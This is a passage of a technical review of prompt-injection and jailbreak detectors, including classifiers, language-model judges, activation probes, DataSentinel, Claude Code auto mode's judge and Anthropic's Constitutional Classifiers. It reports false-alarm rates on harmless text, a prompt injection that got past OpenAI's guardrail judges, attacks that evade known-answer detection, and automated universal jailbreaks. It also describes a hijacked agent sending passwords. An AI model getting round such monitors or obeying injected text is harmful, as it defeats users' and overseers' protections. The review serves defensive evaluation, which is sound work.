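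DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 but blocks nearly a third of the harmless public prompts. It flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts on the ordinary test, so a company could not have foreseen this problem from that test.

The first three detectors have an advantage on F1 because they trained on similar prompts. ProtectAI v2 did not, and it caught 86% of the attacks while blocking 8.3% of the public prompts, so a detector can catch most of these attacks without blocking a third of those prompts. But it flagged many harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests, so its low rate here may not carry over to other text.

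The hand-written patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and raised no false alarms there, but they flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. They were more than six times as likely to flag one of these harmless prompts about attacks as an actual attack. People who discuss attacks quote the standard phrases, while most attackers in this collection used other wording.

### Disguised attacks, unfamiliar domains and new formats

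The three trained detectors each caught at least 96% of 405 attacks disguised with swapped letters or invisible characters. Their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch attacks disguised in new ways.

Unfamiliar subject matter caused both missed attacks and false alarms, which a single score for unfamiliar domains would hide. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary and at least 99% of those in medical, legal and financial language. It also wrongly flagged an average of 25% of harmless legal texts, though this rate varied widely between training runs. The word-weight model flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts too, but caught 92% of the programming attacks.

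Shire and Kim also changed the format of some hard harmless prompts without changing what they asked. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of them when wrapped in JSON (a common data format), 80% when padded with other text, and 92% when given an official-sounding opening. The detector would have flagged many of these prompts anyway, but the increase is large.

### Why no threshold solves the problem

A company with too many false alarms would normally raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on five training runs of each of their three detectors. No setting gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false-positive rate of at most 0.10 on the public prompts. With F1 kept at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 0.226 for DeBERTa-v3, 0.277 for DistilBERT and 0.241 for the word-weight model. The best single run reached 0.123.

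Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the detectors give very high scores to the harmless prompts they misclassify. In one run of DeBERTa-v3, 63% of the hard harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so any threshold between those values blocks roughly the same third. A threshold high enough to allow most of those blocked prompts would also miss too many attacks. Rescaling the scores to better estimate probability doesn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

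Each trained detector used the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of about 4,000 prompts. DeBERTa-v3's threshold was 0.01 in one run and 0.904 in another, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. The thresholds could vary this much because of the same gap between high and low scores. Few ordinary prompts score in the middle, so F1 hardly changes over most of that range, and a handful of borderline cases can decide which threshold comes out best. The resulting detectors performed almost identically on the ordinary test. The word-weight model's threshold was 0.518 every time because its training always arrives at the same solution.

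The low false-positive rate that Jacob and colleagues propose as a standard is a sensible requirement, but the harmless text used to measure it has to include the kind that detectors wrongly flag. If a company measured false positives only on ordinary prompts, DeBERTa-v3 would look excellent, catching 98.4% of attacks at a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts.

### Retraining on hard harmless examples

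If a detector has learned to treat certain words as signs of an attack, training it on harmless examples with those words should correct it. Shire and Kim added 419 such examples, written the same way as their purpose-written test prompts, and retrained both encoders.

On the purpose-written prompts, the false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% for DeBERTa-v3 and from 48.4% to 1.2% for DistilBERT. On the public prompts, DeBERTa-v3's rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same, and F1 on unfamiliar domains fell slightly for both models.

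The paper calls this pattern "provenance-sensitive over-defense", meaning that whether the remedy works depends on where the harmless text comes from. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on purpose-written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the added examples made no consistent difference to the results on the public prompts. But even 419 examples are under 2% of the training data, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from several thousand more varied examples.

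Other researchers have had similar success when the training and test examples share a source. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) added NotInject examples to an email detector's training data. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, while its F1 on BIPIA's attacks fell from 0.770 to 0.730. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) are more optimistic about retraining. In *CAPTURE*, they report that a detector trained on their generated examples produced far fewer false positives and false negatives on their own data and also did well on outside benchmarks. Shire and Kim point out that the harmless prompts in *CAPTURE* are also model-generated and seeded with trigger words.

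### Words, structure and missing harmless examples

Shire and Kim think that their detectors rely on words and sentence structures that accompany attacks in the training data but also occur in legitimate text. They could check this directly only in the word-weight model, whose strongest signs of an attack included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". About 39% of the public prompts contain terms for systems, tools or context, and 23% contain terms for overriding instructions. The encoders make similar mistakes, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

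DeBERTa-v3 was also more likely to flag public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as some character. It flagged 59% of these and 25% of the others. The source of the prompts had a separate, smaller effect. The false-positive rate was 37% for prompts from LMSYS, 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. The harmless training data included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS.

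The detectors may also block harmless text because they were trained on few harmless examples of rough, unedited writing, though the experiments do not isolate this cause. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, whereas the LMSYS test prompts, about three-quarters of the public set, are exactly as users typed them. If this is a cause, more purpose-written examples would not help much, however many trigger words they contained.

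An experiment in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how a classifier can learn a shortcut when its training data lacks harmless examples. Akhi first trained the classifier without any encoded attacks. In testing, it caught 23.3% of such attacks and passed 92.0% of harmless encoded text. Akhi then added 24 attacks to the training data, 15 of them encoded, but no harmless encoded text. Detection of encoded attacks rose to 96.0%, while the share of harmless encoded text that passed fell to 9.3%. The test used only 50 prompts of each kind, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

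Shire and Kim did not test the obvious next remedy, retraining on harmless prompts from the same outside sources as the test. They also did not retrain with one source left out at a time, which would measure the effect of a prompt's source more directly.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, come closer to testing the first idea, using AgentDojo's simulated agents. They matched attacks with two kinds of harmless example: the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. With these in its training data, a simple text filter flagged 4% of the harmless notices instead of 81%. For probes, which read a model's internal activations, the rate fell from 95% to 11%. When they put the notices in formats that only attacks had used in the training data, the probes' rate fell less,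 from 92% to 49%.

In applications outside the training data, the retrained probes flagged few harmless cases, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89%. A company would probably do best to collect harmless examples from its own application, in every format its agents receive.

### Why these are stress-test rates

Shire and Kim chose the public prompts by topic because they expected those topics to cause false alarms, and wrote the other prompts to be even harder, so the 31.4% is not an estimate of how often DeBERTa-v3 would block a company's users. Attacks mislabelled as harmless are unlikely to explain the high rates. In a sample of 200 prompts from the two sets, the first annotator judged 197 clearly harmless, and a second, working independently, disagreed on only one prompt.

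How often a detector blocks harmless prompts in use depends on how much of the traffic resembles these prompts. Suppose DeBERTa-v3 blocks 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts and 1.2% of all other harmless prompts, as it did in the tests. If 1% of an application's harmless prompts are security-related, the detector would block about 1.5% of all harmless prompts. At a security company's help desk, where half might be security-related, it would block about 16%, or one in six.

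## Language-model judges and internal probes on unfamiliar attacks

Shire and Kim trained their detectors on about 27,000 labelled prompts. A large language model is trained on far more text, including much about fraud and hacking, so it might recognise attacks unlike any in a small classifier's training data. A company can use such a model as a judge, by asking it whether something is an attack, or train a probe to detect attacks from the model's internal activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested both methods. Probes that scored nearly perfectly in ordinary tests did much worse on attacks from a source absent from their training data, and the judge's results depended heavily on the wording of the question.

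### Asking for a verdict

The operator of a judge writes a fixed instruction that explains what counts as an attack and what form the answer should take. For each check, software adds the suspicious text to this instruction, often with the user's request, and sends everything to the model. The software then converts the model's answer into a decision to block or allow.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a judge of this kind, which developers can add to their own agents. The judge checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal before the call runs, then checks the returned data in the same way. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to a stranger, the judge should flag the transfer. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the sample configuration sets the confidence threshold at 0.7.

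The confidence score a model writes out is crude because many different inputs get the same number. In OpenAI's tests, the default judge (GPT-4.1 mini) could catch at least 95% of attacks with about two false alarms, judging by its precision. Yet OpenAI lists its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate as zero. The test had only 97 harmless samples, so a single false alarm exceeds 1%, and if one harmless sample gets the highest confidence, any threshold that excludes it also excludes every attack. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed that rate as 98.6% for the same model. With so few harmless samples, neither number is much use for choosing a threshold.

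### Training a probe

As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These are its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that Fomin used most, each list has 4,096 numbers. He trained his main probe in three steps:

1. He ran each labelled text through the model and saved the last layer's activations for the final token of the user's message. That token comes after the rest of the text, so its activations can reflect all of it.
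2. He set up a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. With *h* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, the formula is: score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).
3. A standard program adjusted *w* and *b* to bring the scores of attacks close to 1 and those of harmless texts close to 0. The error is −log(score) for an attack and −log(1 − score) for a harmless text, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from fitting quirks of the training data.

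This method, logistic regression, adjusts only 4,097 numbers and leaves the language model unchanged, so training takes minutes once the activations are saved. Training an encoder such as DeBERTa adjusts millions of numbers.

The probe's detection rate depends heavily on which token it uses. On unfamiliar emails from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, it caught 71% of attacks using the last token of the user's message and 29% using the last token of the input, which belongs to the markers that open the model's turn. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the probe did better with the last token of the input, catching 65% rather than 43%.

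### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract passwords, ordinary prompts and business emails. In the usual test, five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles the texts, trains on four-fifths of them, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every text has been tested. The probe reached an AUC of 0.996 in this test.

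He then trained it on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random harmless text scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models of different sizes, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

The most worrying result for an email assistant comes from the Enron collection, real emails from a bankrupt energy company. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained on none of them wrongly flagged 17.4%. Detection was also unpredictable. When neither probe had trained on InjecAgent's attacks, the one on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them and the one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

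Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a probe that identifies a text's dataset can often label the text correctly without recognising an attack. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. One removed the activation patterns that best identify a dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, rising 21 points on LLMail-Inject but falling 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that some of the patterns that identify a dataset also help identify attacks. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. When he deleted the ones he had identified in a related probe, its results barely changed.

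Some of the drop in AUC may also come from combining the scores of many separate probes, one for each left-out dataset, because some probes give higher scores than others. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A company would face the same difficulty, because it has to set a threshold before it sees the next unfamiliar text.

### Four wordings of one question

Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, on 10,054 texts from three collections of indirect injections and three of harmless text. He tried four wordings of the question.

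| Detector | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, question with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe on the same model | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Naming the attack improved both numbers, so a good wording does more than make the judge stricter or more lenient. The "security analyst" wording flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes it useless for an email assistant despite its otherwise impressive results. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with another small model, Mistral-7B. (Yupei Liu is a different researcher from the one who tested the fifteen classifiers.) When asked whether a text contained injected instructions, Mistral-7B answered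 yes for between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of text.

The probe caught 22 percentage points more of the attacks than the best usable judge, at nearly the same false-positive rate. Both use the same Llama model, which makes the comparison fairer, but Fomin used only the judge's written verdict and so could not adjust its threshold. Zhuowen Liu had instead used the probability of "yes" as a score. Liu's two judges, one of which used the same Llama model, caught more than half the attacks on agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate.

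*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows how much the threshold can matter. Delaunay tested two newer small models as judges that answer with a single token. At a threshold of 0.5, they caught 52% and 67% of attacks with no false alarms. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, they caught 95% and 97%. He had only 150 harmless queries, so one or two of them determine that threshold, and the attacks came from Tensor Trust, a game in which players type their attacks directly. Still, Fomin's judge would probably have done better with an adjustable score.

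The probe also loses its lead when false alarms have to be rare. In Fomin's tests, at a 0.4% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%. Detectors for tool outputs need a false-positive rate at least this low. These figures contradict Fomin's introduction, where he says that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates.

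Two other released classifiers failed in opposite ways on Fomin's collection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. A detector from deepset caught more than 99.9% of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Both companies started from the same DeBERTa encoder, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

### Attacks that fail and attacks that work

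A detection rate counts every injection equally, including those the model would have ignored. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated the attacks a model obeyed from those it ignored. They gave 2,000 attacks to each of two open models and tested five methods that use internal signals.

PIShield is a probe that, like Fomin's, learns to distinguish injected from clean text. On the Qwen model, it had an AUC of 0.898 for attacks that failed but only 0.637 for attacks that worked, where 0.5 is chance. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's instruction to the outside text. Its AUC was 0.949 for attacks that worked and 0.691 for those that failed. Both detectors showed the same pattern on the second model, from Google's Gemma family.

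A likely reason is that blatant injections leave a strong trace in the activations but are easy for the model to refuse, while subtle ones leave less trace and are more likely to work. The two groups of attacks may also differ in length, wording or source, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt some methods to a common test. But if the pattern holds more widely, an ordinary detection rate overstates how much harm is prevented by a probe that detects the presence of an injection.

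### A judge processes the attacker's text

Unlike a probe, which outputs only a number, a judge follows instructions in text, and its input includes text from the attacker. The judge separates instructions from data no more reliably than the agent does, so an attacker can write an injection that also gives the judge instructions.

In October 2025, soon after OpenAI released its guardrails, two researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a simple prompt injection to get past the guardrails' judges and obtain harmful output (McCauley and Schulz, 2025, *Same Model, Different Hat*). They call the design inherently flawed because if the same type of model both answers and judges, an attacker can compromise both in the same way. They showed that a bypass was possible but didn't measure how often one succeeds.

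In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on judges that grade answers succeeded 25.3% to 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and more often against a small Gemma model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now old, and grading answers is a different job from spotting attacks. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that look for unsafe content. One attack, which changes how the harmful answer is written, lowered detection by an average of 12% across ten judges. In the worst case, one judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5%, so the average is a poor guide to how a company's chosen judge will perform.

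Small encoder classifiers avoid this weakness because they do not generate text and attackers cannot persuade them to give a different answer. However, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* warns that attackers may still find inputs that these classifiers get wrong.

### Protecting the judge

The simplest reply to McCauley and Schulz is to use a different model as the judge, so that an attack has to work on both models. This makes attacks harder, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports some that fool a model and its separate detector together.

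A more thorough defense is to keep the hostile text away from the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether the coding agent may take an action without asking its user. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs, where injections arrive, or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it. If a file tells the agent to post passwords to a web address and the agent obeys, the judge sees a command the user never asked for, without seeing the file that prompted it. Because the judge lacks this context, it sometimes can't tell where a detail in a command came from. A separate probe scans the tool outputs and adds a warning for the agent when one looks like an injection.

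On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the judge blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data thefts and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The simulated thefts resemble what a hijacked agent would do, but none of the three tests used injections. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Johann Rehberger got an attack through auto mode in three or four of every five attempts in August 2026, although a commissioned evaluation with 72 scenarios had recorded no successful attacks.

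Giving the judge a narrow question also helps. OpenAI's judge only has to decide whether an action or a result fits the user's goal, not whether a text is malicious, and its instructions tell it not to flag actions that are merely unhelpful. But as Liu points out, the question determines which attacks a judge can catch. For example, paying an invoice that contains a criminal's account number fits the user's goal, so OpenAI's judge could miss it.

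Structured output limits the judge to a few fixed fields or a single word, so the software can always interpret the answer and hostile text can't make the judge produce a long, misleading explanation. Hostile text can still change a "yes" to a "no". Delaunay tested models with the most restricted output, which return only a probability for each permitted answer, and cites other researchers who flipped such decisions with hostile text.

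### DataSentinel: a detector trained to be easily hijacked

Yupei Liu and colleagues used the weakness to detect attacks. They built on known-answer detection, in which the software tells a separate model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the suspect text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the text has probably diverted the model, and the software raises an alarm.

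With an ordinary model this is unreliable, because a model that resists injections will repeat the key even when an injection is present. DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be easier to hijack. It also trains it against a simulated attacker who wants to hijack the protected model while leaving the key in the detector's answer. Let *K* be the detector's error in repeating the key, and *T* the protected model's error in carrying out the attacker's task. In simplified form, training looks for the detector that minimises

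average over attacks of [max (−*K* − α*T*)] + β × average over clean texts of *K*

In the "max" step, the attacker changes the malicious text to make both errors small. The defender then adjusts the detector to make *K* large on those attacks and small on clean texts. Three rounds of these alternating steps were enough. The constants α and β set the balance and were both 1 in the main tests.

DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of the clean texts in any of seven types of task, and missed at most 7% of existing attacks in any combination of tasks. Known-answer detection without DataSentinel's training flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of one strong kind of attack. The clean texts were mostly short, such as text messages and sentences from film reviews, so DataSentinel's low false-positive rate may not carry over to the formatted tool outputs that other detectors wrongly flagged.

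DataSentinel can also fail when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. When both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, it missed 87% of attacks designed to evade it. The attacker then needs only misleading data, so the text contains no new instruction that could stop the detector from repeating its key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found a more general weakness in known-answer detection. Its handwritten attack reliably evades this kind of detection without access to the models' internals.

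### The cost of checking every tool output

Delaunay measured the delay of judges that answer in three ways. The table compares his results with the delays that OpenAI, Liu and colleagues, and Meta report for their own detectors. The measurements come from different hardware, so only large gaps in delay mean much.

| Detector | Delay per check | Delay for 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.02–0.09 s | 1–4 s |
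| Judge, one-token answer | 0.08–0.11 s | 3–4 s |
| DataSentinel | 0.7–1.6 s | 28–64 s |
| Judge, short structured answer | 1.0–6.7 s | 39 s–4.5 min |
| OpenAI's judge | 1.5–5.9 s | 1–4 min |
| Judge, reasoning before it answers | 29–52 s | 19–35 min |

OpenAI's judge checks both the tool call and its output, so an agent that makes 40 tool calls would wait twice as long as the table shows. If each machine processes one output at a time, judging a million tool outputs a day would take one or two machines with a one-token judge and at least 330 with a reasoning judge.

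A probe on the agent's own model requires almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the tool output anyway and the probe only computes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers. But the probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The company could run a second, open model just for the probe. This would take about as much computation as a judge that outputs one token, since each needs a single pass through a model.

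Reasoning before a verdict slows a judge down and doesn't reliably improve detection enough to justify the delay. One of Delaunay's reasoning judges, built on Qwen3.5-4B, hit its 2,048-token limit on 63 of 300 queries, 59 of which were attacks. His software counted unfinished answers as harmless, so the judge caught only 55% of attacks. Counting them as alarms would have raised that to about 95%, with false alarms on about 3% of harmless queries. Fomin had to drop a fifth prompt wording, which asked Llama to reason first, because the model never reached a usable verdict on the attacks.

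Anthropic's auto mode saves time by reasoning about only some tool calls. Calls to a fixed list of safe tools skip the judge. For other calls, the judge first gives a one-token answer under instructions to block when in doubt, and this stage stops 8.5% of harmless actions. In the second stage, the same model reasons about only the stopped calls and clears most of the harmless ones. With the shortest delays in the table, such an arrangement would take about 2.5 seconds per harmless call on average instead of 29. The second stage cannot catch an attack that the first has let through, so the first has to block more readily. A probe can also serve as the first stage, and Anthropic uses probes in its deployed jailbreak filter.

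## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: detecting jailbreaks

Anthropic's filter is meant to catch jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm lies in the answer. A detector that misses the request can still catch the jailbreak in the answer, which Anthropic can examine while the model is writing it. People can phrase a request for help with a weapon in countless ways, but a useful answer has to contain the help in some form.

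*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the filter to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A non-expert building such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps and can't tell when one is wrong. In the paper's simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry or fill some gaps from a textbook, so the true protection is probably weaker.

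### From a written list to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list, in plain language, of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic turns it into a detector in four steps:

1. Staff write the two halves of the list. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software discards any refusals.
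3. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a language model on the result, together with a large pool of harmless text from contractors.

The allowed half of the list matters because a classifier trained on chemistry only in harmful examples would learn to block harmless chemistry too, much as Shire and Kim's detectors blocked talk about attacks. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data. This takes longer than adding a text signature, but the updated classifier may also catch rewordings.

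The 2025 version had two classifiers. One examined the prompt, and Anthropic also trained it to block prompts that set up a code for the answer. The other scored the answer after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. If *p*ₜ is that estimate after *t* tokens, training minimises

sum over all *t* of error(*p*ₜ, label of the whole answer) + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

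The second term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. During training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the current score to the highest score so far in the answer. This matches how the detector works in use, where the software ends the answer once one score crosses the threshold, and a later low score can't restart it.

Users can watch an answer appear without waiting for a check at the end, but they keep any text they received before the classifier raised an alarm. During testing, an error in the surrounding software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after an alarm, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

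### What the January 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. They estimate that 183 people actively participated and that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. The attackers tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six.

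The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. The researchers then built a version that used less computing, targeted only chemical weapons, and had a longer list of allowed content. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

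These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the one that was too strict to use, while the practical one faced only automated attacks in that study. The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. With rules for the full range of weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

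The researchers also replayed a sample of the contest's prompts to measure each layer's effect. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on the normal model. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without protection because many contestants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the defenses.

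According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public bounty did eventually produce one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### Scoring the whole exchange

The first generation of classifiers scored the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that such attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% and 32% under two of the attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

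Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores each batch of tokens in the answer together with the prompt. An answer in an agreed code looks much more suspicious beside the request that set up the code. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to check the answers.

To save computing, the researchers added a lightweight first check, as in Claude Code's auto mode, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the more compute-intensive classifier. In an intermediate version, a smaller language model did the first check and passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations passes on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, the software adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the total with a threshold. The system refuses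 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage clears more than 99% of what the probe flags.

A probe that runs while an answer is being written has a difficulty that a probe on finished text does not. Many harmful answers start with harmless sentences, but the training label covers the whole answer. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, call the average *z*ₜ, and weight the error at each position by

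*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all positions)

Positions where the probe gives a low score get almost no weight, so a low score on a harmless opening is barely penalized. A high score that raises a false alarm in a harmless answer gets a lot of weight, as it should, because one alarm ends the answer.

The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two detectors made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Fomin's probes did much worse on unfamiliar data, but his tests also changed the kind of text and attack, whereas Anthropic's probe faced new attackers who were all after the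 same kind of information.

The table compares the versions. An attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Test queries | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
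| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in computation. Anthropic puts the final version's extra computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Refusals fell by less than the company's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the researchers' own version of the earlier pair refused only 0.073%, and measured against that, the reduction is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% rate was measured on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic over a month in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores traffic without acting on it. That rate includes any real attacks the system flagged, so the rate of wrongly refused exchanges is at most 0.05%.

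Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk attacks, with about a one-in-eight chance of producing one or none. The final version is therefore probably better than the earlier pair, but there were too few high-risk attacks to rank the three newer systems.

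Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, using automated tools and much effort. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this attack evaded the deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. The bounty hours are therefore a better guide to the difficulty of manual attacks than to what a well-equipped attacker can do.

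### Broader filters on Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model, with classifiers for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. When a classifier raises an alarm, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

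This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. That rate isn't directly comparable with the older rate of 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges. But at the older rate, a session of 20 exchanges would have about a 1% chance of an interruption, so the broader filter probably interrupted people several times as often.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only those requests. The company says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got no further than this margin, including one from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Weaker models could find the same flaws, but the report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic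 withdrew the model for almost three weeks. It restored the model with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine programming requests more often.

The fallback makes outside testing harder. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

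In August Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. The company checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content but published no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more attacks through.

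Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

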